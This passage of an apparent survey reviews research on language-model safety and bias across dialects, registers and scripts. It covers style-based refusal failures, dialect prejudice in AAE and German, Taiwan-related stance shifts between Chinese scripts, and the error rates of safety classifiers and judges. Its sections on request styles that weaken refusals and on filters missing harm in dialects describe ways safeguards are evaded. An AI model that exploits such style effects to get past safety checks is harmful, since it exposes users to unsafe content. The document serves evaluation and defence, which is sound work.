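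The intent is the same here, but the user is asking for a different kind of text. A poem about a crime is usually less useful to a criminal than a set of instructions, and a model might reasonably agree to write one and not the other. Shakespearean English is the closest of the six to a change of variety, but even there the user writes in modern standard English and only the answer changes. Still, if the variety of the answer affects safety, a dialect test in which models nearly always answer in the standard form would miss the effect. In the sample of replies that people labelled for *SalamahBench*, almost all were in MSA, whatever the dialect of the prompt.

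### Harmless training in one style

Xiao and colleagues also tested a possible cause. A model trained on thousands of harmless requests in one style may learn to treat that style as a sign that a request is harmless. Where they could inspect a model's training data, the style patterns that raised the unsafe rate were more common in it than the patterns that didn't.

To test this directly, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 harmless requests in a single style and measured how its rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests in that style changed. They then repeated the training with a few safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) added. These examples either kept their original mix of styles or included 50 that matched the style of the harmless requests. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

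| Style | No safety examples | Mixed-style safety examples | Matched safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Training the model on harmless examples in a particular style made it much less safe when requests used that style. Ordinary safety examples reversed much of this effect, and safety examples in the same style reversed all of it. In a related test, harmful requests for a list succeeded more often after training even when their wording differed from the training requests, so the model had learned something about lists in general, not just a fixed phrase.

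This seems to conflict with *IndoSafety*, where safety examples in formal Indonesian also protected the colloquial register. The results probably differ because of the other data used in training. Sailor2's extra training consisted entirely of safety examples, so it did not learn to treat colloquial requests as harmless. Llama's included 10,000 harmless examples in one style, which taught it to treat that style as harmless. A developer who adds a large amount of harmless dialect text to a model's training, in order to serve the dialect's speakers better, is closer to Llama's case. Adding fifty safety examples in the dialect would be an easy precaution. However, these experiments have not shown that dialect has the same effect as a request for a poem, and a test with real dialect data would be more convincing than the analogy.

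### Slang that changes the meaning

Native speakers can try to keep a request the same in formal and colloquial Indonesian. This is harder with slang, because an expression's meaning often depends on who is using it and what came before. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, studied the slang of people born from 2010 onwards. Mehta was at a middle school in California at the time, and so belongs to this group.

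The researchers collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos, and discussed them with 24 people aged 11 to 14. Some of the expressions can be friendly or hostile depending on context. When players watching a skilled builder say "let him cook", they mean that he should be allowed to carry on. When a player has just announced that he can beat someone, the same words followed by laughter and skull emojis mock him. "You ate that up" is praise for a drawing, but under a selfie, with "I guess" and a skull emoji added, it is an insult. In the researchers' example, the user then deletes the selfie post.

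Mehta and Giunchiglia tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on each expression's basic meaning, how that meaning changes with context and whether the expression could be harmful. The young people, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators did corresponding tasks. The study found significant gaps in the models' understanding, including their understanding of harassment that looks innocent to an outsider.

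This is evidence about recognising harm in messages between people, which is a moderation system's task. A chat model that receives a harmful request has to decide how to respond to the sender. If it doesn't understand the slang, it might answer without noticing the harm or, as with Arabizi, give a useless reply. The study measured neither outcome, so it can't show that slang helps harmful requests avoid refusal.

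It does confirm that a slang test needs more than matching dictionary meanings. A tester could build on the two "let him cook" conversations by putting the same expression into a friendly context and a hostile one, having young speakers confirm that the meaning differs, and checking whether the model's decision follows the context. A second pair, expressing the same intent in slang and in standard English, would isolate the effect of style.

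The specific gaps that Mehta and Giunchiglia found are probably out of date. The models they tested are several generations old, and newer ones could have learned these expressions from the web, though young people may have since replaced them with new ones. A model's knowledge of slang always trails current use by at least the time since its training data ended, so a fixed list of expressions gets easier for models each year even if they handle new slang no better.

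### Polite and formal language

Formal language can also be difficult for models. Javanese has speech levels that differ in vocabulary, and speakers choose among them according to the respect they owe the listener. Using *LORAXBENCH*, a set of language tasks for 20 languages of Indonesia, Aji and Cohn (2025) found that changing the register affected how well models performed, particularly for registers that are uncommon on social media, such as Krama, the high level of Javanese.

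In Javanese, then, models can handle the courteous form, Krama, badly, plausibly because they were trained on less of it. If so, the risk for any register depends on how much text in that register a model was trained on, regardless of how formal it is. *LORAXBENCH* measured ability, not safety, so it does not show whether Krama raises or lowers the unsafe response rate.

The evidence on register is thinnest for English. Haq and Saldías changed only the instruction before a harmless prompt, Xiao and colleagues changed the form of the answer, and Mehta and Giunchiglia tested recognition. None of them gave a model the same harmful request in formal English, casual English and slang, with speakers confirming that the intent was equal. Tests of politeness also need to keep the request the same. Adding "please" or "could you possibly" changes only how it is phrased, but explaining why the user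 wants the information changes the request itself.

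## Experiments on value judgements across dialects and scripts

A model can refuse the same harmful requests in every variety and still treat speakers of those varieties differently. Studies of "values" or "bias" measure three things. Some test what a model assumes about a speaker, for example whether it rates someone who writes African American English (AAE) as less intelligent. Others test which moral or political positions it expresses, such as on whether Taiwan is part of China. A few test how respectful and useful its replies are. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Haq and Saldías's finding of slightly more negative replies fits none of the three, because those replies described people in Wikipedia articles, not the user.

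### The matched-guise method

Sociolinguists have long used matched guises to study prejudice about speech. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers on traits such as intelligence. In the strictest form, one person makes both recordings, so any difference in the ratings must come from the language.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method to language models. They put a tweet into a phrase such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability that the model would continue with a given adjective. Then they did the same with a standard English version of the tweet. The prompts never mentioned race. For an adjective *x* and *n* pairs of tweets, the association with AAE is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

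*q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [P(x | AAE tweet) / P(x | standard tweet)]*

A positive score means the adjective is more probable after AAE than after standard English. The team used 2,019 AAE tweets with standard English translations and 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety. The unrelated tweets differ in topic as well as dialect, which makes the comparison less controlled but more realistic, since two job applicants would also write about different things. The two sets gave similar results, and the team pooled them.

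### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

The team tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of surveys, begun in 1933, that asked Americans to pick the traits typical of various ethnic groups. GPT-4's five strongest associations with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call the stereotypes prompted by dialect covert and those prompted by naming the group overt. For all five models, the covert stereotypes were more negative than those in any of the human surveys.

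Dialect also affected the models' decisions when they matched speakers to occupations. AAE lowered the probability of the average occupation by roughly 4% to 5% (a mean score of −0.046). The models linked AAE least with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist and professor, and more with jobs such as cook and guard. Across occupations, the strength of the link with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

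In two hypothetical trials, the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted AAE speakers in 68.7% of cases and standard English speakers in 62.1%. When the defendant was already guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. The very small published p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the same tweets recur across models and prompts. The agreement between models is better evidence. Every model tested convicted AAE speakers more often, and all except T5 also sentenced them to death more often. T5 was an exception because of its base version.

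The team tested Appalachian English and text with random errors to check whether a model might react this way to any non-standard text, and neither explained the results. A single feature of AAE, such as "finna" for the near future or "be" for habitual actions, was enough to trigger the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

Larger models processed AAE better but showed stronger covert stereotypes. Training on human feedback did not help either. The team compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on such feedback, and rated their top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The overt stereotypes improved from −0.22 to 1.05, while the covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant change. (The journal prints the first figure as positive. The reported test result fits only the negative figure in the preprint,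 *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024).)

Most of these models were never chat assistants, and no one would use GPT-2 to decide a verdict. The trials are best read as a sensitive measure of association, not as a forecast of what a court's software would do.

### Separate and side-by-side ratings

A recruiter who uses a model to rank applicants will often show it several at once. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether this worsens the prejudice. They gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini and asked for scores from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The models rated each tweet separately in one condition and saw both versions of a tweet together in the other. The team ran each prompt five times and kept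 the most common score.

The gap is measured as Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated tweets separately, the standard English version did better on nearly every trait, mostly with small or medium effects. The gap in articulation ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 across the three models, while the gap in determination was below 0.2.

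Showing DeepSeek-V3 the tweets together increased its effect sizes by 52% on average. The table gives the mean side-by-side scores, with standard English first and AAE second.

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |
| Politeness | 3.75 / 3.15 | 3.26 / 2.64 | 2.83 / 2.26 |
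| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Laziness | 1.43 / 1.72 | 1.76 / 2.14 | 2.12 / 3.02 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03 / 3.29 | 2.57 / 3.23 | 2.70 / 4.11 |

Aggression and incoherence are missing here because GPT-4o-mini's published figures for them look wrong. Its aggression scores for standard tweets have a mean of 1.20 and a standard deviation of 1.08, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. Its incoherence score is higher for standard tweets, but Kondapally and colleagues write that the model scored those tweets lower on negative traits.

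Most of the widest gaps are on traits that describe the writing. A model that applies the norms of standard English will rate "nite nite" as less sophisticated than "Night night". The gaps in intelligence ratings are smaller, at 0.3 to 0.6 points, but harder to excuse, because both tweets in a pair mean the same thing.

It is less certain that the comparison itself caused the increase. The prompt for separate ratings requests scores for the content of a tweet, while the side-by-side prompt requests scores under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2". The second wording encourages a judgement of people, which alone could widen the gap. Llama also refused 42% of the AAE prompts and 39% of the standard ones when it rated tweets separately, but only 11% of the pairs, so its two conditions cover different tweets. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase, and the evidence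 is strongest for DeepSeek-V3.

Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini when the models compared tweets side by side, but it made DeepSeek-V3 and Llama less biased when they rated tweets separately. These results don't match Kondapally and colleagues' broader statement that labels intensify bias across all models and traits.

### Training a model to give equal scores

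Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model to give both versions of each tweet the score it had given the standard English one on its own. The method is called counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, because the score should be the same as if the speaker had used the other dialect.

In side-by-side ratings, the training narrowed the gap on four traits and widened it on eight, including intelligence. The paper is inconsistent about separate ratings. Its list of contributions includes intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but in its results section the gaps on both grew, while those on laziness, unsophistication and incoherence narrowed. It's unclear how much the training helped overall. An instruction not to let dialect influence the scores also had mixed effects.

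As a side effect, the training made Llama more willing to score people. Its earlier refusals had usually cited rules against profiling or judging individuals, which is a reasonable response to a request to score a stranger's laziness from one tweet. After the training, it refused only 5.5% of AAE prompts and 2.9% of standard ones, and its scores still differed between the two dialects.

### German dialects

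In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found much the same prejudice in German. They took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated the texts into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Ten models then received a passage and its translation, attributed to "Writer A" and "Writer B". The results were similar for all seven varieties, although linguists usually class two of them, North Frisian and Saterland Frisian, as languages separate from German.

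In an association task, the model assigned each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. In a decision task, it wrote a short profile of each writer and then matched them to options, such as a careers stall for psychiatrists and one for farmworkers. Both tasks produce a score *b* from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. For decisions, the share that follows the stereotype is

*(1 + b) / 2*

GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education, so it gave the dialect writer the less educated role about 95% of the time. In the decision task, 117 of the 120 combinations of model, trait and condition showed a significant bias. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

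These scores look far more extreme than Hofmann and colleagues' results partly because the model had to choose between two writers and could not answer that the texts gave no reason to prefer either. A slight leaning can then decide nearly every case, so a score of 0.91 measures how consistently the model leans one way, not how strongly. Consistency matters more than strength, though, when a system has to pick one of two applicants.

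Bui and colleagues also compared dialect with standard German in which they had randomly altered about half the words. The models associated every trait except friendliness more strongly with dialect than with the altered text, so bad spelling alone does not explain the associations.

In another condition, the prompt replaced the passages with a description of the writer, such as "writes in Alemannic German dialect". This usually produced more bias than the dialect itself. In the decision task, 52 of 60 comparisons were significant, and the description produced more bias in 88% of those. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that models were much more positive about African Americans when the prompt named their race than when it showed their dialect. The two results are compatible because one prompt named a race and the other a dialect. Developers train models not to disparage racial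 groups, but may never have included dialect speakers in that training.

The newest model in these experiments on AAE and German is GPT-5 Mini, from 2025, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 judge dialect speakers.

### Tone and usefulness of replies

Fewer studies have measured how a model treats users who write in a dialect. In 2024, Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now obsolete, informal prompts written by native speakers of ten varieties of English. Burke (2025) reports in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* that replies to varieties such as Indian, Irish and Nigerian English were 18% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension than replies to American or British English. Burke also describes a 2025 study in which Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave vague or wrong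 answers to people who wrote in AAE, and did worse when they also made typing errors.

### Political positions in two Chinese scripts

The two Chinese scripts allow a cleaner comparison than most dialects, because a program can convert one to the other, character by character, without changing the wording. Writers in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional characters, and writers in mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia use Simplified ones.

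Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, used such a conversion to test two compressed open-weight models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash Next. Each test item was a pair of opposing statements, one in line with Taiwan's government and constitution or the documented record and the other with Beijing's position. The model answered yes or no to each, in three phrasings. The score is the average over the pairs of

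*P(yes | Taiwan's side) − P(yes | Beijing's side)*

The scale runs from −1 (always siding with Beijing) to +1 (always siding with Taiwan). Sixteen pairs were about sovereignty and three were about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Three control pairs had the same form as the sovereignty pairs but were about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

| Model and subject | Traditional | Simplified | English |
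|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, sovereignty | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Qwen, sovereignty | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Bolt, 1989 | +0.34 | +0.20 | +0.43 |
| Qwen, 1989 | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Bolt, other countries | +0.96 | +0.94 | +0.99 |
| Qwen, other countries | +0.94 | +0.92 | +0.94 |

Changing the script shifted Bolt's score on sovereignty by 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.73) and Qwen's by 0.29 (0.21 to 0.37). For the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, Bolt's probability of "yes" was 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. Results on the controls barely changed, so poorer reading of Simplified Chinese cannot alone explain these differences.

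Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament, and the choice of which side counts as positive reflects that. This choice doesn't affect the size of the gap between scripts, because reversing the scale would change only the signs. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the state's official name, and named the People's Republic in full, both models' scores moved towards Taiwan's side in every script, but the gap between scripts remained, at 0.49 for Bolt and 0.24 for Qwen.

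On open questions about 1989, Qwen refused seven of nine times in each Chinese script and nine of nine times in English. Counting only refusals would have shown no difference between the two Chinese scripts, even though the positions on sovereignty differed.

Two related tests suggest the effect is wider. Ko cites one in which Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, passed all ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified. An earlier benchmark, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), found that 15 of 17 models took different stances on Taiwan in Chinese and English. Its Chinese text used only Traditional characters, so it measured an effect of language, not of script.

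### Words and names from Taiwan and the mainland

Script can also affect judgements unrelated to sovereignty. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked eleven models to name 110 things from their definitions. Each thing has different names in Taiwan and mainland China. Pineapple, for example, is *fengli* in Taiwan and *boluo* on the mainland. When prompted in Traditional characters, the models repeatedly gave the mainland word for an average of 37.5 items. When prompted in Simplified characters, they repeatedly gave the Taiwanese word for an average of only 4.4.

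The team then asked the models to choose an employee from ten Taiwanese and ten mainland names, with no other information. Most models chose Taiwanese names more often, despite the earlier preference for mainland ones, whether the instruction was in English, Simplified or Traditional Chinese. This held in about two thirds of the trials in which both groups had the same mix of men's and women's names. The popularity of the names did not explain the preference either. Part of the cause seems to be a bias towards particular characters. Baichuan 2, for instance, picked the surname Chen more often in its Traditional form (陳) than in its Simplified form (陈).

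A model can use mainland vocabulary, favour Taiwanese job candidates and change its position on sovereignty depending on the script, so these results don't support a single bias towards the mainland or Taiwan.

### Missing tests in Arabic and Serbian

There seems to be no published test of whether a model's moral or political answers change between Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and a dialect. Such a test could use the questions in *NileChat* (2025), which compares Arabic-capable models on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The questions cover 13 areas, such as religion, migration and trust. A researcher could put them to one model in both MSA and Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic.

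Serbian would be another good case, because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) tests how Google's Gemma models internally represent the same Serbian sentences in the two scripts, but not which values the models express. Both scripts are common in Serbia, so a writer's choice of script is weaker evidence of where they live than it is in Chinese. The choice isn't perfectly neutral, since Croatian and Bosnian also use the Latin alphabet.

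### Is the model responding to the script or the region?

A script, like a dialect, is a clue to the user's region. When a model's answers change with the script, it may be inferring where the user lives and adapting to that. It may instead be continuing the text as similar text usually continues, without inferring anything about the user.

Ko offers some evidence for the second explanation. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, 14.5% of the Simplified documents that mentioned Taiwan contained terms typical of Beijing's framing, against 3.9% of the Traditional ones. A model trained on such text would learn to associate Simplified script with Beijing's position. The sample is the kind of text open models learn Chinese from, though it is not the training data of either model.

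The effect of naming the state also fits this explanation. In Simplified characters, Bolt's probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 0.91 when the prompt called it "Taiwan" and 0.23 when it used "the Republic of China (Taiwan)". This drop would be expected if the model was repeating a formula that normally contains the shorter name, but not if it was adapting to a mainland user. Ko notes that the official name may itself signal a Taiwanese source, so the result is not conclusive.

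A direct test has to state the user's region. Ko came close by giving a modified version of Qwen a short instruction that placed the user in Taiwan. The score rose to +0.97 in Traditional and +0.95 in Simplified, and the gap between the scripts almost disappeared. But the instruction also asserted that Taiwan is a sovereign state outside Beijing's jurisdiction, which is what the items asked about, so the model may have been following that claim and ignoring the user's location.

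In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) show how to separate language from region, although they compared English with Arabic, not two varieties of one language. They gave JEV, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, a 24-question values survey. The prompt described a Saudi respondent, an American respondent or no specific respondent, and they ran each version in both languages.

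JEV's default answers, given with no respondent described, scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic on a scale from its answers for an American respondent (0) to its answers for a Saudi one (1). Asking in Arabic therefore did not make the answers more Saudi, while stating the respondent's nationality had a large effect in both languages. However, the Arabic default moved to 0.53 in one of the eight prompt formats, so testing only one format could have given the wrong impression.

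The same crossing would work for Chinese. A tester could run Ko's items in both scripts, with the user in Taipei, in Shanghai or nowhere in particular, and calculate

*script effect = score(Traditional, Taipei) − score(Simplified, Taipei)*

*region effect = score(Traditional, Taipei) − score(Traditional, Shanghai)*

If the script effect disappears once the prompt states the region, the model was probably inferring the region from the script. If the effect remains, the script has its own influence. If the region effect is near zero, the model does not adapt to region even when the prompt states it, so inferences about region could hardly explain the original gap. The prompts without a region would need some neutral detail about the user, because Gemma's behaviour changed when Haq and Saldías added any biography.

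Naming a region can itself introduce stereotypes. JEV's Saudi and American answers differed in roughly the direction that published surveys suggest, but the model reversed the difference in long-term orientation, a measure of how much people value the future over tradition and the present.

### When adaptation is fair

Some adaptation to a language variety clearly helps users. A student in Taipei who asks in Traditional characters for the name of a fruit should get the word people use in Taiwan. Models often fail at this. Qwen answered 42 of 81 Traditional prompts in Simplified characters. Lyu and colleagues define an ideal model as one that matches its vocabulary to the script. In hiring, the ideal model declines to choose by name, or at least picks Taiwanese and mainland names equally often. These definitions agree with the standard set out at the start, that language and local facts may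 vary but the substance of an answer should not.

Adapting a model's values to the user's dialect or script has some justification on questions of custom, such as how to address a parent-in-law, because giving everyone the same moral outlook may impose one culture on the rest. The justification is much weaker on questions of fact. One of Ko's items is about whether Taiwan is under the jurisdiction of the People's Republic. Bolt scored +0.75 on it in Traditional characters and −0.84 in Simplified, but who governs Taiwan doesn't depend on the reader's script. On disputed questions, such as whether Taiwan ought to be independent, a model can describe the main positions in either script and let the user decide.

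The inference is also often wrong. Someone in Singapore who writes Simplified Chinese has no particular reason to want Beijing's position, and neither do many people in mainland China. Users can't correct the inference because the model doesn't tell them it has made one. If the answer included "assuming you live in Shanghai", they could object.

Naming the dialect openly in the prompt doesn't solve the problem when the model is judging a person, since Bui and colleagues found that it increased prejudice. German dialect speakers are more likely to live outside cities, so a model that guesses "rural" will often be right. That guess might help with a question about bus services, but its accuracy doesn't justify sending one applicant to the farmworkers' stall and the other to the psychiatrists'.

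## Human checks of safety classifiers and automated judges

Most of the unsafe response rates in the earlier sections come from a classifier or a language model, not from human judges. If the automated judge makes different mistakes in different varieties of a language, it can create a gap between their measured rates or hide a real one.

A safeguard classifier can be used as a filter or a judge. A filter blocks harmful requests before they reach a chat model, or harmful replies before they reach the user. A judge scores saved replies after a test. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that the Singapore government built for both uses.

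A safety filter that misses harm in a dialect leaves people less protected, and one that flags harmless dialect blocks ordinary messages. The same errors in an automated judge give developers inaccurate safety measurements. Missed harm makes a model look safer in that dialect than it is, and false flags make it look more dangerous.

### How a judge can create a gap

Let *t* be the true share of replies that are unsafe. A judge's recall, *r*, is the share of unsafe replies that it flags, and its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake. Then

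*measured rate = t × r + (1 − t) × f*

Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies in each of two language varieties, one of them a dialect, and 100 replies in each are unsafe. An automated judge wrongly flags 2% of the safe replies in both varieties, but it catches fewer of the unsafe replies in the dialect.

| | Standard | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 100 | 100 |
| Judge's recall | 90% | 60% |
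| Unsafe replies flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Safe replies flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Measured unsafe rate | 10.8% | 7.8% |

The dialect looks three points safer, although the model behaved identically. Judge errors can also hide a real gap. If 150 of the dialect replies were unsafe, the judge would flag 90 of them and 17 safe ones, for a measured rate of 10.7%.

Even small increases in the false-positive rate matter because most replies are safe. If the judge wrongly flagged 6% of safe dialect replies instead of 2%, the dialect's measured rate in the original example would be 11.4%, and the dialect would look slightly worse than the standard form. A human-labelled sample from each variety would give both error rates, and a tester could then solve the equation for *t*.

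### Three classifiers against human labels

Abdelnasser and colleagues checked the three classifiers they used on *SalamahBench* against human judgements of 1,440 replies. The sample has 20 replies for each combination of harm category and prompt variety, divided equally among the three Arabic models. Two experts labelled each reply, and a third settled disagreements. The two experts agreed on 85.8% of the safety labels, so even a very good classifier could not match them perfectly.

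The final labels are 610 unsafe and 830 safe. The last column of the table follows from the published accuracy and recall.

| Judge | Accuracy | Unsafe replies flagged | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 543 (89.0%) | 153 (18.4%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 143 (23.4%) | 32 (3.9%) |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 41 (6.7%) | 21 (2.5%) |
| Majority vote of the three | 67.8% | 174 (28.5%) | 28 (3.4%) |

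Accuracy alone flatters the weaker classifiers. Labelling every reply safe would score 57.6%, so PolyGuard is barely better than no judge at all.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. Across all six varieties, Qwen3Guard, the best available judge, gives ALLaM 2 the lowest unsafe response rate (4.4%) and Karnak 1 the highest (19.8%). With PolyGuard, Karnak 1 has the lowest rate (0.8%) and ALLaM 2 the highest (2.0%).

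PolyGuard's errors also help to explain its odd result for Qwen 3.8, a lower unsafe rate in Moroccan Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Qwen3Guard showed a higher rate in Moroccan Arabic, and much of the increase came from intellectual property, a category in which PolyGuard flagged only 1 of the 69 unsafe replies.

Qwen3Guard was the sensible choice for the main analysis, but its measured recall of 89.0% is probably higher than its recall on the full benchmark. The team sampled roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies to have enough unsafe ones to study. The published figures imply that Qwen3Guard had flagged exactly half of the sample in eleven of the twelve categories, but it flagged only about 11% of the Arabic models' replies in the full runs.

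People judged 67 of the 744 unflagged replies in the sample to be unsafe. These misses matter because unflagged replies are far more common in the full benchmark than in the sample. If the team sampled at random within the flagged and unflagged groups, weighting each category by its real share of flagged replies puts Qwen3Guard's recall at about 60%. This estimate is rough because it is based on few misses, but it suggests that the published unsafe rates may be too low.

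Low recall need not distort a comparison between varieties. If both error rates are the same in each variety, the equation reduces to

*measured gap = true gap × (r − f)*

In that case, the judge would make a real gap look smaller but could not create a false one, and Karnak's true rise in the dialects would be larger than the published average of 3.9 points.

It is not yet known whether the error rates are the same. Abdelnasser and colleagues report accuracy by harm category but not by variety. The sample contains 240 replies to prompts in each variety, so they could calculate accuracy by variety from their existing labels. With about 100 unsafe replies per variety, the margin of error on recall would be around six points, small enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the example above.

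Qwen3Guard's errors vary by category. It flagged 31 of 87 safe replies about child sexual exploitation, but only 1 of 77 about defamation. Its accuracy on child sexual exploitation was 70.8%, slightly below what labelling every reply safe would have achieved.

Qwen3Guard is also less reliable at detecting refusals, where it matched the human label on 72.6% of replies. Refusal rates measured with it, including those given for *SalamahBench* at the start, are therefore less certain than the unsafe response rates measured with it.

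### Dialect prompts, standard replies

In the sample, 98.5% of replies were in MSA, so Qwen3Guard rarely had to judge replies in dialect. This makes the false gap in the worked example less likely, though the replies could still differ in content or clarity.

The check gives almost no evidence about judging dialect, because only 22 replies were in a regional variety. Of these, 15 were Moroccan, and ALLaM wrote 13 of those. Even the count of 22 is uncertain, because the two experts initially disagreed about the variety of 27 replies. Abdelnasser and colleagues describe Qwen3Guard's reliability on dialect replies as unstudied. Arabic models are getting better at answering in dialect, so a future run of the same test could face the problem of judging dialect replies, which this one mostly avoided.

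Some judges, such as the Arabic classifier FanarGuard, need the prompt as well as the reply, so they have to handle dialect in the prompt even if the reply contains none. FanarGuard was 84.2% accurate on 120 replies, but labelling every reply safe would have been 80% accurate, and it flagged only 7 of the 24 unsafe replies.

Arabic chat models also did poorly as judges. They had to choose between four labels (safe, unsafe, controversial and refusal), which is harder than choosing between two, so their scores are not directly comparable with Qwen3Guard's. Karnak was right on 59.3% of replies, ALLaM on 51.3% and Fanar on 47.0%. Fanar's accuracy was 65.6% on Karnak's replies but 38.3% on its own. Errors this uneven could distort comparisons between models as well as between varieties.

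### Classifying prompts written in dialect

A filter on incoming messages has to handle whatever the user types, not only MSA. To test such a filter, Zaghouani and colleagues trained MARBERTv2, a model built from about a billion Arabic tweets, on 70% of *ArabicDialectSafety* and tested it on another 20%. The table gives its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual labels. An F1 score combines recall with precision, which is how often the classifier is right when it applies a label.

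| Variety | Test prompts | Harmful or harmless | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian | 348 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| MSA | 2,328 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 1,030 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Egyptian | 438 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Algerian | 193 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Moroccan | 469 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| All | 4,810 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The overall score is 0.95, but Moroccan prompts, which make up a tenth of the test, account for roughly 60 of the 143 mistakes on whether a prompt was harmful.

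The Palestinian and Algerian tests were easier because every harmless prompt is about adult content and no harmful prompt is, so a classifier could separate them by topic alone. MSA and Syrian are better comparisons with Moroccan, because all three include harmless and harmful prompts on the same subjects. Moroccan still scores 0.11 lower than either.

Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that MARBERTv2 was pretrained on too little text from North Africa west of Egypt. This is plausible, since the training set has about as many Moroccan prompts as Egyptian ones. But a separate team wrote the Moroccan prompts, while the Syrian team wrote the MSA, Syrian and Palestinian ones, which make up about three quarters of the dataset. MARBERTv2 may partly have learned what the Syrian team considered harmful.

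MARBERTv2's score of 0.69 for identifying the kind of harm in Moroccan prompts may be misleadingly low. The model was right on 81% of both Moroccan and Algerian prompts, but its Algerian score is 0.80. The score is an average over the kinds of harm, and no Moroccan prompt is about adult content. If MARBERTv2 labelled even one Moroccan prompt as adult content, common scoring software would count that category as a zero in the average, which would lower 0.80 to 0.69.

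General chat models were much worse than trained classifiers at filtering harmful prompts. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each given 14 examples, scored between 0.70 and 0.74 at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their accuracy was 81% to 84%, while labelling every prompt harmful would be about 80% accurate. A simple classifier based on words and letter sequences scored 0.93. Adding the name of the dialect to the prompt made almost no difference, except that Llama 3.1's score fell from 0.74 to 0.70. The trained classifiers may score lower outside this dataset because the same people wrote the training and test prompts.

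### The judge behind the low Arabic rates

Zaghouani and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to judge replies from seven chat models, which led to the unsafe rates of 0.2% to 4.6% reported earlier. One person relabelled 242 of the replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 77.7%, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. The formula for kappa is

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Solving this for chance agreement gives about 60%. If both judges had rarely used the label "unsafe", they would have agreed by chance far more often than that, so at least one of them must have used it often.

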